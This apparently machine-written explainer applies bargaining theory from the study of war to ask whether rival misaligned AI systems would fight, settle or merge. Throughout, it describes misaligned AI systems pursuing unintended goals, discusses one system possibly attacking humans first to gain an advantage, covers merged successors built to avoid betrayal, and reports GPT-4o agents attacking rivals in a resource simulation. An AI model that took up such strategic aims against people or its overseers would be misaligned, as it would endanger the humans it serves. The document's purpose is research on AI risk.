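# Would Rival Misaligned AI Systems Fight Each Other? Causes of Lasting Conflict and How to Assess Them

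## What counts as conflict between misaligned AI systems

A misaligned AI system is one that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that most work on AI safety concerns a single system. The usual worry is what that system would do to people. If several misaligned systems exist at once, their goals may differ from one another as well as from human goals. Two such systems could need the same computers, energy or territory for incompatible purposes, and each might be strong enough to hurt the other. They might fight, strike a deal, or join forces against the humans who built them. The tools for judging which outcome is most likely come mainly from political science, where scholars developed them to explain wars between states.

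### Why there could be several, with different goals

Several companies and at least two states are trying to build very capable AI, and they may succeed at about the same time. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from a forecasting nonprofit, describes three American companies whose AI progress is within about a month of each other. A Chinese company is more than six months behind them and catches up by stealing a rival's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The leading American system and the Chinese system are both misaligned. A third system looks more trustworthy the longer its overseers test it, so there may be fewer misaligned systems than powerful ones.

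Running many copies of an AI system does not necessarily add many parties to a conflict. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that one to five companies might each run a million copies of one to three top systems. He counted these as roughly ten minds, because copies of the same system share its values.

Those ten minds could want different things because of how they were trained. Much of modern training relies on reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for behaviour its trainers like. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the reward depends on what a system does, and that its reasons for doing it remain largely unknown. Two systems could therefore earn the same rewards for different reasons, then behave differently in situations that training did not cover.

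Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, showed this on a small scale. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and some with two targets in sequence. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, many of them new to it, and recorded which it chose. The agents' choices were mostly coherent, although nothing in training required that. Values from the first stage of training persisted after the second. When the two targets shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably. These agents are very different from frontier AI, but the result suggests that two laboratories could use the same training ingredients and still produce systems with different goals.

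*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from large language models too. The researchers gave twelve leading models from four developers over 300,000 requests that set one value against another. In more than 220,000 cases, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly. Anthropic's Claude models leaned towards ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini towards emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok towards efficiency. Even two Claude models of the same generation often disagreed. However, the researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement, and a preference for efficiency in answering users is not yet a goal that would give AI systems a reason to fight.

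A rough calculation shows how easily goals could diverge. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland recalled that the AI 2027 team saw perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of AIs developing the particular goals described in their scenario, because exact goals are so hard to predict. If we assume, for illustration, that no single goal has more than a 20% chance of emerging from a training run, and that two runs are independent, then the second run has at most a 20% chance of producing the same goal as the first.

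AI systems from different developers may not be independent, since developers draw on similar data and methods. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) compared which sentences models from 11 vendors picked out of web documents. Two models from 2024 agreed at +0.056 on their scale, little more than human readers agree with each other, while two from 2026 agreed at +0.178. These results concern how models read, not what goals they have, but they are evidence against assuming that separately trained systems must have little in common.

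Two AI systems with the same kind of goal can still be rivals. Hammond and colleagues distinguish identical preferences, like those of teammates who want the same result, from symmetric ones, like those of contestants who each want to win the same prize. Two systems that each seek resources for themselves have symmetric preferences. AI systems can also clash without being misaligned. Hammond and colleagues warn that systems that faithfully serve their principals, meaning the companies, states or people they were built to act for, can end up in conflict when those principals quarrel.

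### Costly conflict and its forms

Suppose two systems, A and B, dispute a stock of resources worth 1 to whichever holds it. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would do 0.1 worth of damage to each side. (All numbers about A and B are illustrative.) The standard way to value such a gamble is expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's worth multiplied by its probability. War is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. These are the two sides' *war values*, what each expects to get from fighting after subtracting the damage.

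"Utility" here means a score for how strongly a party favours an outcome. It doesn't imply pleasure or selfishness, and a system devoted to proving theorems would have a utility just as a greedy system would. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, cautions that some real AI systems may instead follow a messy set of rules of thumb that no such score captures. In the maze experiments, a single score per object correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would favour in about 90% of pairs, so the approximation worked well there, though the only objects were coloured shapes.

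The two war values add up to 0.8, while the stock is worth 1. If A took 0.6 and left B 0.4, each would be 0.1 better off than if they fought. War between them is therefore a *costly conflict*, an outcome worse for every party than some other outcome they could have reached. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* uses this definition (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities or better). Hammond and colleagues use a slightly broader one, which includes any outcome where at least one party could be made better off without making anyone else worse off, provided the parties' goals are neither identical nor completely opposed.

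Under this definition, whether a conflict is costly depends only on what the parties themselves value. A war that ruined human cities without harming anything A or B cared about would be a catastrophe for people but not a costly conflict. A bloodless conquest is not one either, because if B hands over everything without resistance, no other outcome would suit A better.

Open war is one of several ways to waste resources. The table gives an invented example of each main way and compares it with the peaceful split.

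| Form | What happens | A ends with | B ends with | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful split | A takes 0.6, B takes 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Open war | Both fight, at a cost of 0.1 each (average result) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Sabotage | A spends 0.02 to wreck 0.05 of B's share | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Executed threat | B refuses a demand, and A spends 0.05 to destroy 0.10 of B's share | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
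| Arms spending | Each spends 0.05 on weapons that cancel out | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

Sabotage between AI systems would probably mean hacking. Hammond and colleagues mention attacks that limit a rival's resources or its capacity to operate, and they expect such attacks to become cheaper and perhaps harder to detect if defences lag behind. An observer who watches only for open war might therefore miss a conflict that had been going on for some time. A successful threat transfers resources without destroying any. But if the target refuses and the threatener follows through, both lose, because the threatener uses up resources doing the harm and may face retaliation.

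Arms spending can happen without any hostile act. Clifton's 2020 agenda describes arms races as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two sides each choose whether to arm. Both lose 1 if neither arms and 2 if both do. If only one side arms, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Each side therefore does better by arming, whatever the other does (0 beats −1, and −2 beats −3). Both sides arming is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice alone, even though both would lose less if neither armed.

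An equilibrium can therefore be bad for everyone in it, and some games have more than one. In the Stag Hunt, another game in the same agenda, each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a lone cooperator gets 0 and its partner gets 2. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and which one results depends on what each side expects the other to do. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* drops the assumption that AI systems will reach an equilibrium at all, because they may have to commit to demands while unsure what the other side has committed to.

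### The puzzle of war

In a purely opposed contest such as chess, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so there is nothing to negotiate about. A and B also compete for every unit, but war would destroy 0.2, and a deal would let them share that 0.2 instead. Clashing goals alone therefore do not show that two systems must fight. That would follow only if A valued B's losses for their own sake, and by enough to outweigh what A would lose by inflicting them.

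The political scientist James Fearon made this the central problem in the study of war. Wars are destructive, so rational states should look for settlements that both prefer to the gamble of fighting, yet wars recur. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) argues that several popular explanations do not address this problem. One is anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could stop them. Anarchy explains why a state *can* attack, but not why it would choose to attack instead of making a deal. Another is that states fight when they expect to gain more than they lose. A's war value of 0.5 meets that condition, but A would still do better with 0.6 and no war. A third is that a declining power attacks before its rival overtakes it. Fearon asks why the rising power would not make concessions to prevent the attack.

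Fearon sets aside two other kinds of explanation for war: that leaders are irrational, and that leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. The second may apply to misaligned AI systems. If a system used its principal's data centres to fight, losing them might not matter to it, except where it had a use for them itself. Its own losses could then be well below the total damage.

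Fearon gives two main explanations for why rational parties fight even when they themselves bear the losses from fighting. Private information about strength or resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it, can stop them from finding a deal they would both prefer. A commitment problem can also stop them from trusting each other to keep such a deal. He considers a third explanation, that the prize cannot be divided, to be logically sound but less convincing.

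### Two claims, one of which must hold

In the 2022 essay on AGI conflict, part of a series with Martin and DiGiovanni, Clifton turns the puzzle into a pair of claims. If AI systems fight, at least one must be true:

- Conflict is not costly by the systems' own lights, so there is no outcome that all of them prefer to fighting.
- Systems capable enough to fight are not yet capable enough to avoid a fight that all of them would rather avoid.

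This distinction is close to a matter of logic, since a mutually preferred outcome either was within reach or was not. If it was and the systems failed to get there, an assessor can examine what they value, and if it was not, the assessor can examine what they are able to do.

Clifton gives two examples of the first claim. A purely spiteful system would try to minimise whatever its rival values, and an unforgiving one would rather punish forever than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Clifton considers these extremes quite unlikely. Weaker versions seem easier to imagine. They matter because they leave fewer deals that both sides prefer to war, which makes every other obstacle to peace harder to overcome.

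A serious objection to the second claim is that very capable systems might be far better than humans at making peace. They could let a rival inspect copies of themselves. They could also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, which is known as a value handshake. In a similar arrangement in the AI Futures Project's scenario, two misaligned systems form a merged entity so that neither can betray the other.

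Clifton's main reply is that early systems might be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can inspect a rival's workings or design a trustworthy successor. Even if they could do these things, the work might be slow, and a system that paused for it could fall behind. Later, a vast AI civilisation might be so complex that a rival could learn how willing it is to fight only by running resource-intensive simulations of it. Even with better tools for keeping promises, both sides might commit to incompatible demands.

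The second claim looks more plausible than the first, at least for the early period, but it depends on the order in which abilities arrive, which nobody knows. It also implies that the risk could fall as systems improve, which is a reason to ask when two systems would meet as well as how they would behave.

### From wars between states to AI

The question is older than AI. In 1959 Kenneth Waltz traced war to international anarchy, and later scholars used simple games to show how fear and greed could trap states in arms races. In 1995 Fearon argued that these explanations also had to show why no bargain was available. Clifton's 2020 agenda applied that approach to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Clifton argued that losses from failed bargains could grow with the power of the parties. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*,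 Goldstein applied the same model to a war between AI and people, and concluded that failures of information and commitment are especially likely there.

There is less work on two misaligned systems in particular. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) conjectures that one of them might attack humans first to gain an advantage over the other, and that a single aggressor could set off a cascade. This is worth taking seriously, but Fearon's objection to the older arguments also applies here, because the paper doesn't show what would prevent the systems from making a deal. It also acknowledges that strong trust mechanisms could avert the outcome.

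Someone judging whether two particular systems would fight therefore has to establish what each wants, how each weighs risk, and whether there is a settlement both prefer to war. They also have to assess the obstacles to agreement, which are what each side can hide, whether either would gain by striking first or early, and whether the two could lock themselves into incompatible demands. Tests of how today's agents bargain provide some evidence, as does whether the systems inherit their makers' rivalry. The stakes depend on how much a race to colonize space would waste and how long a conflict would last.

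## Work out whether a settlement exists that both sides prefer to war

A expects 0.5 from a war and B expects 0.3, so both would do better with a 0.6/0.4 split. Both would also prefer some other splits to war. An assessor needs to know how many such splits there are, what could reduce their number, and how much confidence in peace they justify.

### The bargaining range

Fearon starts with a prize that two parties can divide in any proportion. A gets a share x, between 0 and 1, and B gets the remaining 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes everything. War costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, both greater than zero. If both parties value a gamble at its average payoff, the calculation runs as follows:

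1. A's war value is p − c_A, which is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.
2. B's war value is (1 − p) − c_B, which is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.
3. A prefers a settlement to war if x is more than 0.5. B prefers it if 1 − x is more than 0.3, so x must be less than 0.7.
4. Both therefore prefer any x between p − c_A and p + c_B, here between 0.5 and 0.7.

These divisions make up the *bargaining range*. Its width is (p + c_B) − (p − c_A) = c_A + c_B, the total cost of the war, which is 0.2 here.

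Because p cancels, a change in relative strength moves the range without closing it. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9. If it rose to 0.95, the range would run from 0.85 to 1, which is narrower than the total cost only because A cannot take more than the whole stock. B would then expect −0.05 from fighting, so in this model a party that weak would hand over everything rather than fight.

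The costs in the formula are relative to the value of what is at stake. Fearon points out that they can be large even when a war would do little damage, if neither side has much to gain by winning. The opposite case matters more for AI systems that compete over something very valuable, because the relative costs can then be small even if a war would do great damage. Suppose the stock were worth ten times as much and the damage stayed the same. Each side's cost would fall to 0.01 of the prize, and the range would shrink to 0.59–0.61. Settling would still avoid the same amount of damage, but a small error in estimating p could now lead one side to propose a split that the other would reject.

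What each side already holds also matters. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls a state dissatisfied if it would get more from fighting than it has now. If A holds 0.55 of the stock, neither side is dissatisfied and no concession is needed. If A holds only 0.3, B has to concede at least another 0.2 to prevent an attack. B would still prefer to concede, because it would keep 0.5, compared with 0.3 from war. Powell shows that this preference holds however large the necessary concession is, provided both sides have full information and war destroys some of the stock.

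In that example, B makes the offer and gains the entire 0.2 that war would have destroyed. If A could instead make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, it would ask for just under 0.7 and the gain would go to A. The bargaining procedure alone can therefore shift a fifth of the stock from one side to the other, so both sides have reason to argue about the procedure even when they agree that war would be foolish.

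*Causes of War* (Slantchev 2005) includes "costs of peace" among four mechanisms that can lead fully rational actors to fight. Powell explains that a state may have to maintain forces indefinitely to deter an attack, and that it may prefer to fight if deterrence would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Suppose A and B would each have to spend 0.05 in total on defences under any settlement, and that the winner of a war could stop spending. A would then need more than 0.55 and B more than 0.35, so the range would narrow to 0.55–0.65. If each had to spend 0.1, the range would vanish. The quantity to estimate is therefore the cost of war minus the cost of reaching and keeping a settlement, including any inspections.

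Fearon's result needs three further assumptions: that there is a true probability that A would win, that neither party likes gambling for its own sake, and that the parties can divide the prize or compensate each other for it. Fearon doubts that the last assumption often fails. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Powell goes further and argues that when fighting is costly, both sides always prefer some agreement to war, even if the prize is indivisible or the parties like risk. Powell thinks the difficulty is that the parties may be unable to commit to that agreement.

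If Powell is right, this check will almost always find a settlement that both sides would prefer, at least before accounting for what it takes to maintain it, so the check is a starting point for the assessment. Lake and Wan (2025) compare the bargaining view of war to Galileo's idea of motion in a vacuum. It describes an ideal in which negotiation works efficiently and war does not occur, so that scholars can ask what gets in the way in practice. They trace the ideal to the economist Ronald Coase's conditions for efficient bargaining: a framework of legal liability, perfect information and no transaction costs. States rarely come close to meeting these conditions, but advanced AI systems might.

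### The case that capable systems would avoid war

The simplest way for A and B to avoid war would be to predict its result and divide the stock accordingly. If both calculate that A would win with probability 0.6, they arrive at the 0.6/0.4 split. More capable systems should be better at predicting the result and at finding out why their predictions differ.

If the result is hard to predict, they could replace the war with a contest that uses few resources, such as a simulated war that both accept as realistic, and honour the outcome. Clifton describes a lottery that uses no resources and gives each party the same chance of winning as the war would. The lottery would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, the same as the split. In Clifton's example, a party with a secret weapon proves its strength only after the other has committed not to use the information to do harm.

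The most ambitious proposal is for the two systems to build a successor that serves both. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list message, compared AI systems to companies that can either trade or merge. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of this but have to keep managers and staff working towards the owners' goals. Two AI systems could avoid that last problem by building a third, designed to maximise a weighted average of their utilities, and giving it all their information and assets. They would only have to check the new system during construction, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

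Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single system. Dai and others have since developed the argument on the online forum LessWrong. One suggestion there is that the parties hand over their resources gradually while both watch the shared system being built. The argument is powerful because it only requires each system to prefer more of what it wants to less, and the systems don't have to like or trust each other.

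### What cheap coordination leaves open

A contest such as a lottery doesn't end the dispute if the loser can still fight. Suppose B would accept losing the lottery but A would not. If A loses, it attacks, because war is still worth 0.5 to it and peace would leave it with nothing. B then gets the stock only if it wins both the lottery and the war, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. There is also a 0.4 chance that B has to fight, and fighting reduces its payoff by 0.1. B can therefore expect 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 from agreeing to the lottery, less than the 0.3 it can expect from fighting at once.

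A division inside the bargaining range doesn't have this weakness. If A holds 0.6, attacking would mean giving that up for a war worth 0.5, so A has no reason to attack while relative strength stays the same. Dividing the stock according to the predicted result therefore needs less enforcement than a winner-takes-all contest.

A joint successor would remove the temptation to attack, but each side would have to describe its own goals accurately enough to build them into another system. That may be difficult if the goals are spread throughout a large neural network. Dai also considered systems that can't merge but can rewrite themselves to share a goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that they had. Dai noted that this might fail once only two groups were left, because no third party would remain to do the checking. A and B would be in that position.

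The weighted average is also a problem because it can leave one side with nothing. Suppose every unit of the stock is equally useful for A's goal and for B's, and the successor gives A's utility a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4. Each unit spent on A's goal adds 0.6 to the total and each unit spent on B's adds 0.4, so the successor spends everything on A's goal. The designers could avoid this by writing a 60/40 division of resources into the successor's instructions, but A and B would first have to agree on that division.

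That is a difficulty for all three proposals, because making coordination easier doesn't determine how the parties should share what they save. Suppose A would lose only 0.02 in a war and B would lose 0.18. Both sides now prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.58 and 0.78 of the stock to war. B proposes dividing the stock according to each side's chance of winning, which gives A 0.6. A proposes that they gain equally from avoiding war, which gives A 0.68. Both rules are reasonable and both results fall within the range, so the two sides can agree on every fact about the war and still disagree about the split.

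*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk (a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems), argues that greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily solve this. Each rule for choosing a fair settlement favours someone, the paper points out, as does each procedure for choosing between rules, and so on without end. A party known to accept anything better than war invites others to offer it the bare minimum, so A has a reason to commit in advance to refusing offers it considers unfair, even if that means risking war over 0.08 of the stock.

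The Center also uses evidence from people playing the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Average offers from Western university students usually fell between 42% and 48%, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. People brought up differently seem to learn different ideas of an acceptable offer, and AI systems trained separately might too. Studies in which people from different cultures play each other mostly find less cooperation than when people play within their own culture, but the Center regards this as weak evidence because distrust of strangers could explain the difference.

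The regress shows that no procedure is guaranteed to produce agreement, but agreement could still be likely. People often settle on an equal split or follow precedent without first agreeing on a theory of fairness, and the Center accepts that sufficiently reasonable systems might deliberate their way to a shared rule. It worries that training may not select for systems that do this.

Better coordination could also make things worse before improving them. Clifton warns that if AI systems become somewhat better at making credible commitments, they may also commit to carrying out threats more often, which could increase the total damage. Clifton says the Center's unpublished modelling supports this, but outsiders can't easily judge how much the result depends on the model's assumptions.

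In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases but finds the usual arguments for this uncompelling and overconfident. This is a reasonable position. The arguments show that capable systems would have a strong reason to look for a settlement and some promising ways to reach one, but they are much weaker evidence that the first systems able to fight would have those methods working in time.

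### Six ways to miss a settlement

*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) lists the ways rational agents could end up in a conflict they would all prefer to avoid. The table applies the list to A and B, with invented examples.

| Cause | How A and B could end up fighting |
|---|---|
| Private information that a party can't or won't disclose | A war would cost B only 0.05, so B will concede no more than 0.65. A doesn't know this and demands 0.68. |
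| Inability to commit | Both like the 0.6/0.4 split, but A expects B to grow stronger and then demand more. |
| An indivisible prize and no way to randomise | The stock is a single machine that only one can use, and they have no lottery available. |
| A bad equilibrium | Each attacks because it correctly expects the other to, although both would hold back if they expected restraint. |
| Miscoordination | A commits to demanding 0.65 and B to demanding 0.45, each expecting the other to give way. |
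| Fear of those who punish cooperation | B suspects that A attacks anyone who offers a conditional deal and spares anyone who refuses to deal at all. |

Clifton and colleagues consider the last cause implausible. They also doubt that parties would coordinate on a bad equilibrium when a good one was available.

They believe that the six causes together are exhaustive, and they argue for this informally. Their argument first separates conflicts that can occur in a Nash equilibrium from those that can't. Suppose the parties are in equilibrium, have no private information, and can both randomise jointly and make conditional commitments of the form "I will cooperate if you have bound yourself to cooperate". A theorem published by Kalai and colleagues in 2010 then implies that every efficient outcome that gives each party more than it could guarantee for itself can be reached in some equilibrium.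 So if every equilibrium is wasteful, the parties must have private information or lack one of those two abilities. The only other possibility in equilibrium is that an efficient one exists but the parties are in a wasteful one.

If the parties are not in equilibrium, at least one has misjudged what the other will do. Both may have been trying to reach an efficient outcome but failed to coordinate. Otherwise, one of them chose a strategy that ruled out every efficient outcome, and the only reason Clifton and colleagues can find for doing so is fear of being punished for cooperating. Fearon assumes that rational states will find a good equilibrium if one exists, so his account has no equivalent of these cases.

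Other scholars count the causes differently. *The bargaining theory of war and peace*, a survey of the field, lists close to a dozen distinct rationalist sources of war. This need not contradict a shorter list, since several sources may be versions of the same cause. For example, A and B may fight because deterring each other would cost more than war. Both would prefer a peace in which neither had to arm, but neither can commit not to attack. The underlying problem is an inability to commit, although Powell treats the costs of peace as a separate mechanism. An assessor who looked only for parties likely to break a promise could easily miss this problem.

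Indivisibility is harder to classify. Powell argues that it is a commitment problem, because the parties could hold a lottery if they could trust each other to respect the result. If no lottery is possible, there may be no outcome that both prefer to war, in which case the conflict isn't costly by Clifton's definition. Clifton acknowledges this in a footnote, but the appendix lists the same case as a cause of costly conflict. Indivisibility therefore seems either redundant or misplaced in that list, though this makes little practical difference.

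Different starting beliefs are a more serious obstacle to a settlement. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that two systems could emerge from training with different prior beliefs, for instance because of random differences in how training began. Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.75, while B thinks the chances are even. Their war values are 0.65 and 0.4, which add up to 1.05, so no division of the stock satisfies both. This could happen even if they had told each other everything they know and were fully able to keep a promise.

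Fearon rules this out by definition, arguing that truly rational agents with the same information reach the same beliefs. Clifton and colleagues can't, because they require only that each agent maximise expected utility according to its own beliefs. A and B could still avoid war by simulating it, since A would value the simulated war at 0.75 and B at 0.5, in each case 0.1 more than a real war. But they would have to agree on what to simulate, and their different beliefs might prevent that. An assessor should therefore add different starting beliefs to the list as a seventh cause.

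The number of parties also matters. Suppose A, B and a third system, C, are dividing the stock, and any two of them are certain to defeat the third if they attack it, losing 0.1 of the stock each. In every possible division, some pair together holds two-thirds of the stock or less. That pair could attack the third system and end up with 0.8, so no division is safe unless all three can bind themselves to it. The list covers this problem under inability to commit, but someone who checked only whether A and B could agree would miss it.

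### Two mistaken inferences

Rivals may go to war even when a bargaining range exists. Powell illustrates this with Britain before the Second World War. In standard models that attribute war to missing information, a state that knows exactly what its rival wants always prefers to make the necessary concession. But after Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more certain about what it was facing and less willing to concede. A few days before the war began, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East. Better information made war more likely, which Powell takes as a sign that something other than uncertainty was blocking a settlement.

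An obstacle to agreement doesn't make war certain either. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. These checks should therefore produce a probability of war. If A and B faced three independent obstacles, each with a 10% chance of causing a war, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Real obstacles are unlikely to be independent, but the example shows how several modest risks can add up.

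The opposite mistake is to infer war from opposed goals. Fearon notes that scholars widely but wrongly assumed that rational states could be deadlocked, with no agreement that both would prefer to war. If one AI system wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another wants to fill it with staples, they could divide it. Arguments that they must fight to the death make the same assumption as those scholars. Someone who predicts war between the two systems has to explain why they couldn't agree on a division or why one of them would later break the agreement.

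## Compare what the systems want

The bargaining range of 0.5 to 0.7 assumes that A and B value every unit of the stock equally and care only about their own shares. If they have other goals, a war with the same odds and damage can produce a much wider bargaining range or none at all. To judge how much two systems' goals conflict, an assessor can ask at what point each system would have no use for more, and whether it would give up anything of its own to leave its rival with less.

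### How wide a range different goals leave

In the table, A still wins with probability 0.6, and each side still loses 0.1 from war. Only the goals change, and all the examples are invented.

| Goal | What A and B want | War value for A | War value for B | Settlements both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different needs | Half the stock is computers, which only A wants, and half is minerals, which only B wants | 0.20 | 0.10 | A gets more than 0.20 in computers and B more than 0.10 in minerals |
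| Limited needs | A can use 0.3 of the stock and B can use 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.06 | A gets between 0.08 and 0.94 |
| Unlimited needs | Each always wants more | 0.50 | 0.30 | A gets between 0.50 and 0.70 |
| Rank | Each wants to finish as far ahead of the other as possible | 0.20 | −0.20 | None |

When A and B need different things, each can have everything it wants. When they want the same things but value them differently, each can still get most of what it wants. If the computers were worth 0.8 to A and the minerals 0.2, and the reverse were true for B, giving A the computers and B the minerals would be worth 0.8 to each. However, goals that sound unrelated often require the same resources. A system that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to build telescopes would both need energy and computers.

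When needs are limited, both systems prefer a wide range of settlements to war, because the winner couldn't use most of what it won. This holds even if the stock can't satisfy both. If A could use 0.7 and B could use 0.6, both would still prefer any settlement that gave A between 0.32 and 0.86. A forum post, *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, compares an AI partly motivated by reward to a hungry dog, which is less inclined to help its trainer if spilled food is nearby. Similarly, a system that already has enough has less reason to raid its rival. But a system that wants to be as certain as possible of keeping its 0.3 might want the rest of the stock as a reserve, or want B gone, which would make its goal unlimited in practice.

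Two systems with unlimited goals for the same matter and energy can still divide it. A system that always wants more prefers 0.6 of the stock to a war worth 0.5, and wanting more doesn't make war any better at producing what it wants. Scarcity therefore explains why A and B have a dispute, but not why they would fight over it. An exception is a system that gets almost no value from its share until it holds nearly the whole stock, which can lead it to gamble on war just as a preference for risk would.

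Scarcity didn't determine how language models behaved in a small experiment either. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put pairs of agents in a simulation where energy was running out. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials under the default prompt and in 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. Five other models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy. The percentages could come from as few as six trials per condition, so the exact rates mean little.

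Rank is different because one side's gain is always the other's loss. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) uses the term "competitive preferences" for seeking the highest payoff in one's group. Suppose A and B care only about the margin between them, and war would leave A with 0.5 and B with 0.3 on average, a margin of 0.2. A settlement that gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 produces the same margin, and any other settlement would be worse than war for one of them. War leaves each side 0.1 worse off than that settlement, but neither would see this as a waste because the margin is unchanged. A war between them would therefore not be a costly conflict as defined earlier.

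A third system, C, changes this. If A and B each want to beat the average of their two rivals, a war between them lets C get ahead of both. If each loses 0.1 in the war, B's loss raises A's lead over the average by only 0.05, which doesn't make up for A's own loss. Some settlements are therefore better than war for both A and B.

### Spite

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what others want. The spite can apply to everyone, those who have wronged the agent or members of a particular group. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, give a simple formula in which an agent's utility is its own payoff plus a weight multiplied by someone else's payoff. A positive weight means altruism,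 zero means selfishness and a negative weight means spite.

Suppose A and B each get satisfaction from the other's war losses, worth half the size of those losses. A loses 0.1 in a war but gets satisfaction worth 0.05 from B's loss, so A's net loss is 0.05, and the same is true for B. The range shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.55–0.65, half its original width.

This calculation counts only the damage. Macé and colleagues point out that a spiteful winner also enjoys the loser's smaller share of the resources. If the weight of −0.5 applies to everything the rival ends up with, the calculation runs as follows:

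1. A settlement that gives A a share x is worth x − 0.5(1 − x) to A, or 1.5x − 0.5.
2. War is worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 to A, or 0.35.
3. A therefore prefers a settlement only if x is more than about 0.567. For B, x has to be less than about 0.633.

The range is now 0.067 wide, a third of its original width. If each side gives its rival's payoff a weight of −s, the width is (c_A + c_B)(1 − s)/(1 + s). It reaches zero when s is 1, because each side then cares only about the difference between their payoffs.

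If only A is spiteful, and only about war damage, the range becomes 0.55–0.7, because the least A will accept rises while the most B will concede stays the same. If they settled in the middle, A would get 0.625 instead of 0.6. Spite can therefore benefit A, provided that B knows about it and the two sides still reach a deal.

Spite is most dangerous in a system that is hard to hurt. Suppose A would lose only 0.02 from a war and B would lose 0.18, and each still values the other's damage at half its size. A would get 0.09 of satisfaction from B's damage, more than its own loss, so it would reject any share below 0.67, which is more than its chance of winning. The range of deals both would accept is still 0.1 wide, but B might dismiss A's demand as a bluff.

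### Unforgivingness

Suppose A is unforgiving and would rather fight indefinitely than take less than 0.65. If B would accept anything above 0.3, they can still settle on terms that favor A. If B is also unforgiving and insists on at least 0.4, no division satisfies both. Clifton notes that two such systems would behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, although neither had chosen to make one.

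If war became more destructive for both sides, two moderately spiteful systems would have a wider range of settlements they would both accept. The unforgiving systems A and B would still insist on 0.65 and 0.4, so more destructive weapons would not deter them.

A desire to punish for its own sake can also be hard to recognise, because a system may punish only to deter future wrongs. An assessor could check whether the system still punishes a rival when the two will never meet again and nobody else will find out. Macé and colleagues cite a review of revenge research, which found that people in economic games retaliate even when they know they won't meet their partner again.

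### How training could produce these preferences

Developers are unlikely to want a spiteful system, but some training methods could reward behaviour that looks like spite. The clearest example is scoring agents by rank. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a tournament in which players can sometimes take 100 points from an opponent, undetected and without losing any of their own. Players paid in proportion to their points have no reason to do this, but those who want to finish first do, and would even give up a few of their own points for the chance. The incentive usually weakens as the number of players grows, because a random opponent is less likely to be a close rival, but it remains strong if only two players have a realistic chance of winning.

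Oesterheld suggests splitting the players into two groups. Each player faces only the other group and is ranked only within its own, so nobody gains from hurting an opponent. But in a tournament with 40 players, each would face about 20 opponents instead of 39, so the results would be weaker evidence of which strategies are good.

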